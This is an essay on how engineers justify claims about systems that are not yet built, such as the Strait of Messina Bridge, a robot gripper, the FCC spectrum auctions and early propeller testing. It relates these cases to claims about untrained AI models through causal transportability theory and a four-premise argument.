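# Engineering Design Knowledge as a Model for Justified Claims about Unbuilt AI Systems

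## The form of the claim and the problem of carrying findings to a new system

Engineering design knowledge is the knowledge engineers use to work out how to build something, and what it will do, before it exists. It includes physics and test data, but also much that the sciences do not supply. Philosophers began to study it as a separate subject in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* traces the interest to writers such as Henryk Skolimowski and Herbert Simon, who held that scientists study how things are while engineers ask how things ought to be. This knowledge also matters to people who build or regulate AI, because they make some decisions before the model exists. Engineers are often right about machines that nobody has built yet, and it would be useful to know why and whether the same reason applies to AI.

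This section uses two examples of things that did not exist in early December 2026. The first is the Strait of Messina Bridge, which would join Sicily to the Italian mainland. Stretto di Messina, the company that holds the concession, gives the central span as 3,300 metres in its press kit *The Strait of Messina Bridge* (2026), compared with 2,023 metres for the current record holder in Turkey. In *The Final Design*, the company says that the bridge will come through a magnitude 7.1 earthquake undamaged, withstand winds of over 216 km/h and have a useful life of 200 years. It supports these claims with studies of the fault behind the 1908 earthquake, years of wind-tunnel tests, and more than twenty years of readings from a local weather station, which never recorded a wind above 150 km/h.

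The other is Anthropic's next AI model. On November 30, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with safety progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully they train it. Suppose an engineer at the company went further and said in December that a model trained according to the current plan will refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon. That is the same kind of statement as the one about the wind. People may soon need to judge such statements, since Amodei also wants the law to block the training of models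 past certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept up, and that decision has to be made before there is a finished model to examine.

An AI model can be unbuilt even when its developers have a complete recipe for training it, because the weights that determine what it computes come from the training run. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. There are a huge number of them, and nobody writes them by hand. Developers choose a training recipe, which consists of the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the data, the objective (a score for how wrong an output is), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and other settings. A program fills the weights with random numbers, feeds in some data and scores the output.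 For each weight w, it then works out how the error L would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version, w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the guesses are good, and the finished network uses the weights from the end of the run. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same recipe with a different seed generally produces different weights.

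### A design claim is not a forecast

In the standard picture of design, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a customer's need becomes a list of functional requirements, which engineers translate into physical parameters and then into a blueprint with every detail the manufacturer needs. A requirement states what people want from a system in the world, for instance that trains can cross the strait in a gale, whereas a specification (S) describes how to build the system in complete enough detail to build it. A design claim has the form "systems built to specification S will have property P", where P is something the finished system does or is, such as carrying a load or refusing a class of requests.

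A claim of that form does not include a prediction that anyone will build the system. The Messina bridge project illustrates the difference. Il Post's *Il progetto del ponte sullo Stretto è tornato indietro di otto mesi* (2025) reported that objections from Italy's Court of Auditors had set the project back eight months. By October 2026 the national public works council had given a unanimous favourable opinion, but the project still had to get past a government committee and then the auditors again, as Calabrò (2026) reported in *Ponte sullo Stretto, Ciucci a StrettoWeb*. If the committee refused, the company's forecast of a 2032 opening would fail, but the claim about the wind would be as well justified as before.

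If nobody ever builds to S, then "everything built to S has P" is true simply because there are no exceptions, and "everything built to S lacks P" is true for the same reason. Engineers mean something stronger, that if someone were to build to S, the result would have P. So the grounds for a design claim have to hold whether or not there is ever an instance to inspect.

The property also has to be definite, and in published claims it sometimes isn't. A heading in *The Final Design* gives the wind speed as over 300 km/h, but the text under it gives 216 and the press kit gives "over 200". The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Messina Bridge* gives "up to 216". Evidence that supports the lowest of these figures might not support the highest.

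### Reweighting a finding for a new site

Most of the evidence about a new system comes from other systems. The transport problem is how to determine when a finding about one population or system holds in another that may differ from it.

Suppose a robot gripper successfully picks up 99% of light parts and 90% of heavy ones. At the test site 80% of the parts are light, so its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 97.2%. At a new site only 20% are light, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.90, or 91.8%. The gripper has not changed, yet it fails nearly three times as often (8.2% of attempts, up from 2.8%). A buyer who assumed the test site's overall rate would hold at the new site would be wrong, but could predict the new rate correctly by weighting the separate rates for light and heavy parts by the new site's mix.

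Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write this reweighting in general form:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)

P stands for probabilities at the site already studied, and P* for probabilities at the new one. The outcome is y (a successful grasp), the treatment is x (using this gripper), and z is the condition that varies between the sites (light or heavy). The upright bar means "given". do(x) means that somebody sets x deliberately, as in an experiment, rather than observing cases where x happened to occur. For example, if workers at the test site had handled the heavy parts themselves, the gripper's ordinary record would look better than its performance on all the parts. Σz means the sum over every value of z. The left-hand side is the success rate to expect if someone installs the gripper at the new site. The right-hand side calculates that rate from experiments at the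 old site and a count of light and heavy loads at the new one.

Pearl and Bareinboim's own example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. The paper acknowledges that demographers had been reweighting by age for about a century, and it adds an account of when this is legitimate. The formula is valid if, once the load and the use of the gripper are fixed, knowing the site would not improve a prediction of success. The variables in z must also have been measured, and the treatment must not affect them. And the old site must have had every kind of case that the new one has, a condition that *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) states for populations in general. If a third of the new site's parts are oily and nobody has tested an oily part, there is no success rate for oily parts to reweight.

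These conditions are easy to break without noticing. Suppose the test crew recorded the colour of each box instead of its weight, and at the test site red boxes were always the heavy ones. At the new site 80% of the boxes are red. If the red boxes are still the heavy ones there, reweighting by colour correctly gives 91.8%. If the new site paints its boxes at random and has the same mix of loads as the test site, the true rate is 97.2% and no reweighting is needed. The count of red boxes is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skill as a stand-in for age, and conclude that transport is a causal question that statistics alone cannot settle.

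Another mistake is to use a z that the treatment itself changes. Suppose gripping wears down the pads, and worn pads slip. The weights must then come from the distribution of pad wear that would result from using the gripper at the new site, P*(z|do(x)), instead of P*(z). A survey made before the gripper arrives can't provide that distribution.

### Selection diagrams and the missing target

The numbers do not determine which formula applies, so Pearl and Bareinboim show the assumptions in a diagram. An ordinary causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. A selection diagram adds selection nodes, each with an arrow to a variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. In the gripper example, load and gripper each have an arrow to success, and one selection node points to load.

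The diagram has no selection node pointing at success, which means it assumes that a given load and a given gripper produce success in the same way at both sites. The transfer depends on this assumption. If the new site is a cold store and cold stiffens the pads, the assumption fails and the diagram needs another selection node. With a selection node on every variable, nothing learned at the first site carries over. Once the diagram is settled, the rest is algebra, and *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) reports a complete procedure that finds the transport formula for a causal effect whenever one exists. The hard part is knowing where the selection nodes go, which Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population.

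The definition of transportability poses a further obstacle for an unbuilt system. Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal effect transportable if, given the diagram, one can compute it uniquely from observations in the source, experiments in the source, and observations in the target. For the gripper, observations in the target are easy to get, since somebody can visit the new site and count loads. At Messina, the weather station provides them for the wind. But when the target is the new system itself, there are no observations to use. Nobody can observe how the unbuilt deck moves in that wind, or how an untrained model answers a question.

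Later theory relaxes this requirement but requires other assumptions. In *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions*, Forastiere, Li and Baccini (2024) ask what would happen if a government repeated the COVID-19 restrictions of spring 2020 at a later stage of the epidemic. They can't observe the future population, so they need assumptions about how its characteristics will evolve. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) defines transportability from several sources and a diagram. It includes a case in which observations from one place and experiments from another together determine the answer for a third, though neither source fully matches the target.

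*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) does without target observations by seeking an upper limit on the error, rather than its exact value, across every causal model that fits the source data and the diagram. One example shows why such a limit is useful. Anyone choosing between two classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) on source performance alone would pick the one that does worse in the target. That classifier errs 1% and 4% of the time in two source settings but 49% of the time in the target, because it relies on a variable whose mechanism shifts. The other errs 3% and 5% of the time in the sources and 4% in the target.

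All of this work still needs a statement of what the new case has in common with the old ones, and for an unbuilt system someone has to supply it before the system can be examined. An engineer may be better placed to do this than an epidemiologist, because the engineer chooses what goes into the system. The reweighting formula can't be applied to the Messina bridge as a whole, because its span would be 63% longer than the longest in existence and there is no group of similar bridges whose record could be reweighted. If its designers are entitled to their claim, it must be for some reason other than the success rate of past suspension bridges. The same is true of claims about an AI model that can do things none of its predecessors could.

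### Four premises

An argument with four premises could entitle them to the claim. The division into premises is a reconstruction, and engineers do not necessarily set out their reasoning this way.

1. Conformity: the finished thing meets the specification.
2. Derivation: anything that meets the specification will behave in the stated way under the stated conditions.
3. Environment: the conditions of use lie within those that the design assumes.
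4. Measure: the quantity that engineers specify and test captures the property that people care about.

If all four are true, the finished thing has the property in use. If any one is false, it can still fail even though the other three are true. A supplier could deliver weak wire for the Messina cables, and the bridge could fall although the design was sound. The builders could follow the drawings exactly, and the deck could still start to oscillate in a moderate wind because the analysis had missed something. (*The Final Design* describes winds below 70 km/h as a hidden danger for many bridges.) A storm could exceed the design wind. Or the bridge could stay up but sway so much that nobody dares to drive across, in which case "does not collapse" was the wrong thing to measure. A bridge may survive a false premise by luck, but then the argument did not justify anyone's confidence in it.

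The imagined claim about Anthropic's model can fail in the same ways. A fault in the data pipeline could make the training run depart from the recipe. The run could follow the recipe exactly and still produce a model that helps with weapons. Users could ask for help in ways the developers didn't plan for. The tests might count a reply as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even though it gives dangerous instructions two paragraphs later.

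Doubts about the premises also add up. If each of the four premises has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81% when they are independent and could be as low as 80% when they are not. Strong support for one premise cannot make up for weak support for another. For example, a century of good structural theory gives little reason to trust a bridge if nobody inspected the builders' work.

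The wording of a design claim tends to hide the first premise, because "built to specification S" can describe either what the builders intended or what they achieved. If it describes what they achieved, conformity to S is already assumed, and the general claim needs only the other three premises. Anyone applying the claim to a particular bridge or set of weights must then show that it meets S.

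## What changes when the target is designed rather than found

The best reason to think that design claims escape the transport problem is that the maker sets the target's mechanisms and does not have to discover them. A doctor who wants to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial in New York has to take New Yorkers as they are, but an engineer who wants to carry a result from a test rig to a new machine can design the machine to be like the rig.

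### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists test chemicals on rats to learn how they affect people. The test is a good guide only if the chemical acts in the same way in both species, but anyone who already knew in detail how it acts in people would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem, that one must already know the target to know that a model resembles it, the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains it with three variables. Suppose that X causes Y in one population through an intermediate step Z, and a researcher wants to know whether X also causes Y in a second population. The researcher could check whether X causes Z and Z causes Y in the second population. If both are true, the researcher has the answer, and the study of the first population contributed nothing to it.

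Reweighting does not avoid the circle. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: how common each condition is, how strongly one variable affects another, and which variables affect which. Reweighting corrects for differences at the first level and assumes the populations match at the other two. In one of Khosrowi's examples, extra lessons help pupils in the study population. In the target population, classmates look down on pupils who need extra lessons, and those pupils do worse. A researcher who adjusted for the number of pupils taking extra lessons in the target would shift the prediction in the wrong direction.

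Steel's own remedy is to work out the mechanism in animals and then compare it with the human one only at the late stages, through which any effect must pass. The standard example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species, to a degree that depends on their metabolism. People who ate it had more liver cancer too, but many of them also had hepatitis B, another major cause, so the human figures alone did not establish that the toxin was responsible. In that case, both the exposure and the cancers had already happened. Predicting the effect of a new policy is harder because neither the policy nor its effects exist yet, and the same is true of claims about an unbuilt machine. Khosrowi doubts that the statistical data economists prefer can show, before a policy is tried, that two populations are similar enough.

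Building to a specification still seems to break the circle. A toxicologist has to find out whether people have the rat's mechanism, and the only way to do that is to study the mechanism in people, which would also reveal what it does. A factory manager can order the same model of gripper that somebody else tested, and so knows before delivery that the new gripper holds parts in the same way as the old one. The manager still needs the old test results to know how often the gripper drops things, because the specification establishes only that the two mechanisms are the same.

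The maker can also intervene at each of Khosrowi's levels by restricting what goes into the machine, holding its parts to tight tolerances, or leaving out a connection. If nothing else mattered, this control would eliminate the transport problem for designed things.

### The gripper with a designed target

The gripper from the previous section picks up 99% of light parts and 90% of heavy ones. Suppose it will next be used in a factory that hasn't been built yet, so nobody can count the light and heavy parts there. If a fraction p of the parts will be light, the success rate will be 0.99p + 0.90(1 − p), or 0.90 + 0.09p. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, the buyer can conclude only that the rate will be between 90% and 99%. That is enough for a buyer who needs 88%, but one who needs 95% has to know that at least 56% of the parts will be light.

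Now suppose the designer adds a load limiter, which uses a scale and a gate to send every heavy part to a human worker. Only light parts then reach the gripper, so the rate is 1 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.90, or 99%. The designer can say this without any observations from the new site.

In a third version the limiter's motor sits next to the gripper and warms its rubber pads. Warm rubber may grip better or worse than cool rubber. The selection diagrams for the three cases, with S for a selection node, are:

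```
Unknown mix:      S → load → success ← gripper

Load limiter:     S → load → success ← gripper

Hot limiter:      S → load → success ← gripper
                                ↑
                                S
```

The diagrams for the unknown mix and the cool limiter are identical. The two sites still differ with the limiter in place, since a gate now determines which loads reach the gripper and the test site had no gate. The limiter changes where the weights in the transport formula come from. Without it, somebody would have to measure the mix at the new site, but here the designer has set the mix to all light parts. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, call a causal relation directly transportable when it is the same in both populations and needs no recalibration. In this diagram the success rate for light parts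 is such a relation, and the limiter restricts the gripper to light parts.

Design can also remove a selection node. If the new site is a cold store and cold stiffens the gripper's pads, a heated enclosure can keep the gripper at the test site's temperature. The two sites are then alike in that respect, so the node on success is no longer needed.

But the limiter also reduces the share of arriving parts that the gripper moves, by an amount that depends on the site. If only 20% of the parts are light, the gripper will move 19.8% of all arriving parts with the limiter, compared with 91.8% without it. Calculating the 19.8% requires knowing the load mix. So the designer has avoided the transport problem for the claim "the gripper will pick up 99% of the parts it tries", but not for the claim "the gripper will do most of the factory's lifting", which may be the one the buyer cares about.

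The gate also has to work. Suppose it lets through one in twenty of the heavy parts. If 20% of a site's parts are light, heavy parts then make up a sixth of what the gripper handles, and its success rate is 97.5%. At the test site, where 80% of parts are light, the success rate with the same faulty gate would be 98.9%. The rate depends on the site again because the designer no longer fully controls the load.

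Warm pads weaken the designer's claim more than a leaky gate does. The 99% and the 90% both come from tests with cool pads, so the designer loses the range as well as the exact figure. Bareinboim and Pearl's basic definition of a selection diagram assumes that the same variables affect one another in both places. When the target has an extra connection, they suggest drawing the target's diagram first and then adding selection nodes to it. Here that means drawing an arrow from the limiter to pad temperature and another from pad temperature to success. The designer can then see a remedy, which is to warm the pads in the workshop and retest the gripper. If it then picks up 96% of light parts, the designer can claim 96% without any data from the new site.

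But someone would draw those arrows only if they already suspected that the limiter gets hot. The designer added it to handle load, and would naturally check whether it does. A designer has to find out how each new part affects the others, rather than what the target is like.

### A market that nobody found

The gripper is a toy example, and we need a real case to show how much work this takes. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences to use parts of the radio spectrum, which it had previously awarded through hearings and then by lottery. In *Building economic machines*, Guala (2001) calls these auctions one of the few widely acclaimed and copied cases of economic engineering. They suit the question because economists, lawyers and programmers made this market without an existing one to study.

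They also had examples of what careless design could do, which Alexandrova and Northcott recount in *Progress in Economics*. In the early 1990s, New Zealand sold licences to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, with no minimum price. A university student bid $5 for a small-town television licence and paid nothing because nobody else bid. In 1993, Australia auctioned satellite television licences without asking for a deposit. An unknown company outbid Rupert Murdoch and then failed to pay, and the resales that followed delayed pay television by nearly a year.

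The American designers did not control everything. Before laboratory work began, the government had already decided what it would sell and when, according to *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott 2017, a reprint of a 1997 article). By the autumn of 1993, when Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, began working on the rules, prospective bidders had hired their own consultants and were lobbying for rules that would suit them.

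The philosopher Francesco Guala (2003), in *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, sees the mobile phone licence auctions as a case of making the world resemble the laboratory. Economists more often do the reverse. In 1986 John Kagel and Dan Levin wanted to know whether an alleged market failure in auctions of Gulf of Mexico oil leases was real. They copied the auction's rules, simulated the uncertainty about a lease's value, and recruited professional executives as bidders. Economists had no existing auction to copy for mobile phone licences, so they built one in the laboratory first and then, in Guala's word, "exported" it.

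The idea comes from Bruno Latour, who studied how Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine spread. Latour argued that the public trial of 1881 succeeded because Pasteur had turned a farm into a laboratory, and that the vaccine failed in Italy because people there did not repeat his laboratory's practices exactly. He compared scientific results to trains, which go only where somebody has laid track. Guala thinks this goes too far, since researchers also draw sound conclusions about places they cannot rebuild, as Kagel and Levin did. He accepts that exporting the laboratory may be the safest approach, but adds that it is possible only to the extent that people are allowed to reshape the world to fit the prototype.

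Guala (2005), in *From the Laboratory to the Outside World*, compares this with a television set. Engineers arranged the parts that produce the cathode rays, tested them in the laboratory and the factory, and sealed them in a plastic box (Nancy Cartwright would call the result a nomological machine). The set works in any living room because the conditions it needs are built into the box.

An auction's working parts include people, who cannot be isolated from outside influences. In the laboratory, experimenters give each subject a private figure for what a licence is worth and pay the subject accordingly, which makes most people bid roughly as economic theory assumes. *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics* (Guala 2007) describes economic rationality as a fragile property that designers have to protect by creating the right surroundings. Designers had some success in getting real bidders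 to behave as the theory assumes. Ken Binmore, who helped design Britain's mobile phone auction in 2000, said that every bidder had a game theorist as an adviser, so each company could expect its rivals to behave more or less as the designers had assumed.

Secrecy was harder to carry over. In one of the first American auctions, a company that already held the top bid would often pretend to place another so that rivals could not tell who was leading. But real bidders asked for written confirmation, and a bid assistant had to walk across the room to fetch it, so rivals could see who had really bid. In round 18 the FCC let everyone ask for a confirmation, whether they had bid or not. According to an economist who advised one of the bidders, this only partly worked, because the staff folded the sheet differently for real and fake bids.

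This is the same kind of problem as the gripper's hot motor. The designers wanted paper confirmations to record bids, but the way somebody folded the paper revealed information that the rules were supposed to hide.

### Why the designers had to test the whole package

Two economists who took part, John McMillan and Preston McAfee, gave game theory much of the credit for the auctions' success. In their account, the FCC chose a new kind of auction because theorists predicted that it would produce more competitive bidding and match licences to firms better. If they are right, the designers knew what each rule would do and combined rules to produce the effects they wanted. Alexandrova and Northcott argue that the designers knew much less.

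The FCC had to choose between open and sealed bids. The winner of an auction tends to be whoever has overestimated the prize the most, and sensible bidders hold back to avoid this "winner's curse". If they can see other companies' bids, they learn something about what the licence is worth and can bid with more confidence, which raises the price. But open bids also make it easier for companies to collude, which lowers the price. Game theorists had identified both effects but could not say which was larger. The FCC chose open bids, and McMillan describes the decision as a matter of judgement.

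The choice between bids for single licences and bids for packages was no clearer, because it depended on how much more two licences were worth together than apart, which nobody knew. (The FCC did not allow package bids.) The available models also assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, and hardly any dealt with more than one item for sale, whereas the FCC had hundreds of licences to sell. Nobody could work out what would happen under realistic assumptions, and no model covered the whole auction.

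Laboratory trials then showed that the rules affected one another. In one format the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out until one remained. Some stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they did not want. The resulting price bubble was larger when bidders could see who was still in. Plott warned that a rule hiding this information from bidders might not be enough if they sat in the same room, because they could pick it up from the click of a key or a flicker on a screen.

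An auction designer who chooses between open and sealed bids, between selling all licences at once and one after another, and between packages and single licences has eight possible designs. If each choice changed revenue by a fixed amount regardless of the others, four trials would be enough to predict the revenue of all eight designs, with one trial of a starting design and one for each change to it. If the choices can interact in arbitrary ways, those four trials could not be used to predict anything about the other four designs. Ten such choices give 1,024 designs, and eleven trials would be enough if the effects added up.

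A scientist trying to understand auctions in general would have difficulty here, but the designers needed only one auction that worked. Alexandrova and Northcott describe a model from auction theory as an "open formula", a statement such as "open auctions defeat the winner's curse under conditions …" with the conditions left blank. The designers filled in the blank by searching for a set of rules, software and surroundings in which the effect occurred. They used the theory to decide what to try, but support for the theory was not enough to show that the resulting design worked, so they had to confirm that separately. Because no rule had a stable effect of its own, they had to test the whole package and retest it after every significant change in the environment.

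*How To Build An Auction Machine* (Morett 2019) divides the credit more evenly between the theorists, who drew a blueprint, and the experiments, which produced the data missing from it. Even on this view, nobody could have justified the final design from the blueprint alone.

### Testing the auction before and during the sale

The FCC's rules ran to more than 130 pages. They required each company to keep bidding at a certain level or lose the right to bid later, set the minimum bid increase at between 5% and 20%, and limited how much spectrum one firm could own in any area. Plott's team tested the system in three stages.

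The experimenters first ran mock auctions in which Caltech undergraduates used the FCC's actual software to bid for licences with assigned values. They then hired the same students to wreck the auction by any trick the software allowed, such as withdrawing and then bidding again, and paid them to keep diaries of what they tried. Finally, they fed the data from the mock auctions into a separate program that repeated every calculation the FCC's program was supposed to make, so they could compare the answers.

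The stages tested different premises of the argument for a design claim. The mock auctions showed whether these rules produce good results when people bid in earnest, and the attempts at sabotage extended the test to people who behave in ways the designers might not have expected. The duplicate program checked conformity, or whether the software followed the rules. This check was worth making because, according to Caltech, Plott discovered shortly before the first auction that the bidding software was flawed, and gave the FCC a manual system as a backup.

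The laboratory work also showed which changes to the auction were safe. Plott sat on a committee that advised the FCC on whether to intervene during the first sale in July 1994. His team had found that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the committee could speed up the auction without invalidating the tests.

It was harder to tell whether the auction was efficient, meaning that each licence went to the company that valued it most. Real companies keep their values secret, whereas experimenters know the values in a laboratory auction because they assign them. The researchers therefore ran laboratory auctions that matched the real one as closely as they could in the number of licences, the rules, and their guesses about what the licences were worth separately and together. They compared the length and price movements of these auctions with those of the real sale,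 and found that the price paths were very similar. They argued that since the laboratory prices were efficient, the real prices probably were too.

The price paths only partly meet Guala's own standard for such comparisons, which is that the match should be very unlikely unless the same causes are at work in both places. The rules force prices upward in steps until bidding stops, so any two auctions under those rules will look somewhat alike, whether or not they are efficient. The match also depends on guesses about the companies' valuations, which nobody could observe. And because the comparison needs prices from the real auction, it could help to show afterward that the auction had worked, but it could not be used to justify the design in advance.

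The auctions did well by other measures. Seven of them between 1994 and 1996 sold several thousand licences for a total of about $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. Similar licences fetched similar prices, many companies assembled licences for neighbouring areas, and few resold them in the following years. Alexandrova and Northcott treat these as signs of efficiency, not proof. No one can say how much a simpler design would have raised, either, because the FCC sold the licences only once.

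### What the maker still has to carry over

The auctions support part of the case for design. The rules and software in the real sale matched those in the laboratory because the same people had set up both. Nobody had to survey an existing market to learn how its bidding worked, so the extrapolator's circle did not arise for anything the designers built.

The auction's designers had not designed its bidders, so it was still uncertain whether laboratory results would carry over to them. The real bidders were telecommunications companies with billions of dollars at stake, while those in the laboratory were undergraduates with assigned values. Some of the companies' tactics surprised the FCC, such as raising a bid by far more than necessary or bidding on a rival's licences in retaliation. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* reports that the economists David Porter and Vernon Smith later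 noted that such behaviour had appeared many times in laboratory experiments. Undergraduates can therefore be a better guide than one might expect to the kinds of tricks companies will try, but they are a poorer guide to how often companies will try them or how much the tricks will cost the government.

A design that works in one place also won't automatically work in another. Britain's 2000 auction raised £22.5 billion. Switzerland's ascending auction for four licences that year at first attracted nine bidders, but the weaker ones gave up in the face of strong incumbents, and the government allowed companies to bid jointly. Just before the auction only four bidders remained, one for each licence, and the licences sold for a fifteenth of what the government had hoped. Binmore and Paul Klemperer, who designed the British auction together, concluded that the really bad mistake is to take an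 auction design off the shelf. The Swiss could set the rules but not the number of companies that wanted to bid, and with one bidder per licence, even good rules could not produce competitive bidding.

The FCC later followed the same lesson, at least some of the time. When it planned to allow package bids in a sale of 700 MHz licences, it did not rely on the earlier tests. Cybernomics, a company that helped prepare the sale, designed new trials in which people earned money for successful bids and a bounty for any software error they found, with a second system to check the results. But Porter and Smith criticised the FCC for introducing other rules, meant to curb strategic bidding and speed up the auctions, without testing them.

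Retesting was possible because an auction is easy to rehearse. Before the FCC sold anything, Plott's students had used its software under nearly the same rules, so the claim that the auction would work was a claim that something already run in Pasadena would work again. The designers could get by without knowing how each rule contributed, because they had seen the whole package in operation. Nobody can rehearse a 3,300-metre bridge at full size, so its designers need a kind of knowledge that the auction designers lacked. They have to know how steel, cable and wind act together before anyone has seen that combination.

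## How engineers come to know what a design will do

Walter Vincenti ran a supersonic wind tunnel in the late 1940s and later became a historian of engineering. *What engineers know and how they know it* (Vincenti, 1990) uses cases from aviation to show what designers know and where they got it. The cases help explain how engineers support two of the four premises behind a design claim, derivation and measure. Derivation links the specification to the behaviour, and measure links the quantity tested to what people care about.

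### Six kinds of design knowledge, and perhaps a seventh

Vincenti sorted design knowledge into six categories. Most of them support one premise more than the others, though he did not match them to premises himself.

| Category | Example from aviation | Premise it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts: how a device works and its usual layout | A fixed wing holds the aircraft up while an engine drives it forward | Derivation, in outline |
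| Criteria and specifications: general goals turned into numbers | A limit on how hard a pilot must pull to tighten a turn | Measure |
| Theoretical tools: formulas and concepts for calculating | A formula for the drag of a thin wing at supersonic speed | Derivation |
| Quantitative data: measured properties and recommended values | The thrust and power of 48 model propellers | Derivation |
| Practical considerations: what experience teaches about making and using things | What a riveter can do with a thin metal skin | Conformity and environment |
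| Design instrumentalities: procedures, ways of thinking, judgement | Dividing an aircraft into wing, fuselage and landing gear | None directly, but they help a designer find a specification |

The first category includes the operational principle, Michael Polanyi's term for how the parts of a device work together to achieve its purpose. An aeroplane uses different parts for lift and propulsion, whereas people who tried to fly by flapping wanted their wings to do both. The category also includes the normal configuration, the layout that engineers generally agree embodies the principle best, such as a wing near the middle and a tail at the back. Someone who knows both the principle and the configuration has good reason to think that some aircraft of this kind will fly. Whether a particular one will fly depends on its weight, wing area and engine power, and the designer needs theory and data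 to work that out.

Stacey, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, argue that methods should be a seventh category in Vincenti's list. They define a method as an explicit procedure that one engineer can teach another. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, engineers list the ways a design could fail, then judge how likely each failure is, how serious it would be, and how it could be detected. Vincenti seems to have assumed that engineers who understood a formula would know how to use it. Since he wrote, companies have put more of their procedures in writing, and aerospace regulators require some of them.

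A method of this kind can strengthen the derivation premise by making people look for effects they would otherwise miss, such as the motor warming the gripper's pads in the previous section. How much they find depends on what they already know. Engineers can also apply a method to work too different from what it was made for. Six Sigma began as a way of reducing variation in factory output, and companies later applied it to product development. One of the paper's authors watched a company measure the distance between desks to learn who might be talking to whom. The company said it gained useful insights, but a short distance between two desks doesn't show that the people at them talk.

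The philosopher Mario Bunge gave a more compact account in his 1966 essay "Technology as Applied Science". In his view, engineers work with rules of the form "to get P, do S", and a rule is grounded when known laws explain why it works. For example, iron loses its magnetism above about 770°C, which grounds the rule "to demagnetise iron, heat it above 770°C". A blacksmith might discover the same rule by trial and error and use it just as successfully on iron, but would have no reason to expect it to fail on cobalt, which stays magnetic to over 1,100°C. Someone who knew the law behind the rule would look up cobalt's temperature first. Grounding therefore matters most when an engineer applies a rule to something new.

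Stacey and colleagues, following the philosopher Wybo Houkes, note that it is easy to turn "these values have this consequence" into "to get this consequence, use these values". Doing so tends to leave out the conditions under which the first statement is true. Most philosophers who study the subject now reject the idea that engineering is just applied science, partly because engineers often need a rule before anyone has a law good enough to ground it.

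### Testing propellers without a good theory

In 1916 designers could not accurately calculate from theory how much thrust a new propeller would give. William Durand and Everett Lesley built a wind tunnel at Stanford that winter to measure it instead. Durand wrote in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* that they wanted data from models spread fairly evenly over the range of shapes designers might use.

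This technique is called parameter variation. Durand and Lesley varied five features of a propeller. One was the pitch, the distance the propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through air as a screw moves through wood, which they set to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 times the diameter. They used two values for each of the other features, which were how the pitch varied along the blade and the blade's width, outline and cross-sectional shape. This gave 48 combinations, and for each one they carved a propeller 36 inches across by hand from sugar pine. Because they tested every combination, they did not have to assume that each feature had the same effect regardless of the others. The auction designers did not have the resources to test every combination of their rules.

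Designers needed to know about propellers much bigger than 36 inches, so they also needed a rule for scaling up the results. The rule uses V/nD, the distance the propeller advances in one turn, measured in diameters. Here V is the speed through the air, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. Durand assumed that for propellers of the same shape at the same V/nD, thrust grows with the square of the speed and the square of the diameter. Suppose a 3-foot model gives 10 pounds of thrust at 40 mph. A 9-foot propeller of the same shape, turning at the same rate at 120 mph, has the same V/nD. Its speed and diameter are both three times as large, so it should give 3² × 3² = 81 times the thrust, or 810 pounds.

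Durand and Lesley checked part of this rule by testing four propellers of the same shape with diameters from 30 to 48 inches. The results fell on nearly the same curve, though those for the 36-inch model were slightly high, which Durand attributed to a small difference in its shape.

Durand and Lesley later compared their data with a simple theory that treats a propeller blade as a row of small wings and adds up the forces on them. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, they calculated 300 values for power within the normal working range of 80 model propellers. The theory's figure was too low in 153 cases and too high in 147, and the average difference was 7.6%. For efficiency, the average difference was 3.2 percentage points. They had left out several known corrections, such as one for the way air speeds up before it reaches the blades, because they hoped a single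 adjustment could fix the errors. The errors were too irregular for that, so Durand and Lesley concluded that this version of the theory was good only for rough estimates and comparisons. A fuller theory might have done better, but there was no agreement on the corrections.

The other comparison was with real flight. In 1924 Lesley tested five full-sized propellers on a Vought VE-7 at Langley Field in Virginia, while Durand tested models of the same shapes at Stanford. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, found that efficiency was close to what the models had shown, but that thrust and power were both 6% to 10% higher in flight. Efficiency is thrust times speed divided by power, so if thrust and power are both 8% too low in the model, the errors cancel. A designer could therefore use the models to choose the most efficient propeller, but if they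 were used to match a propeller to an engine, the engine would turn more slowly than planned.

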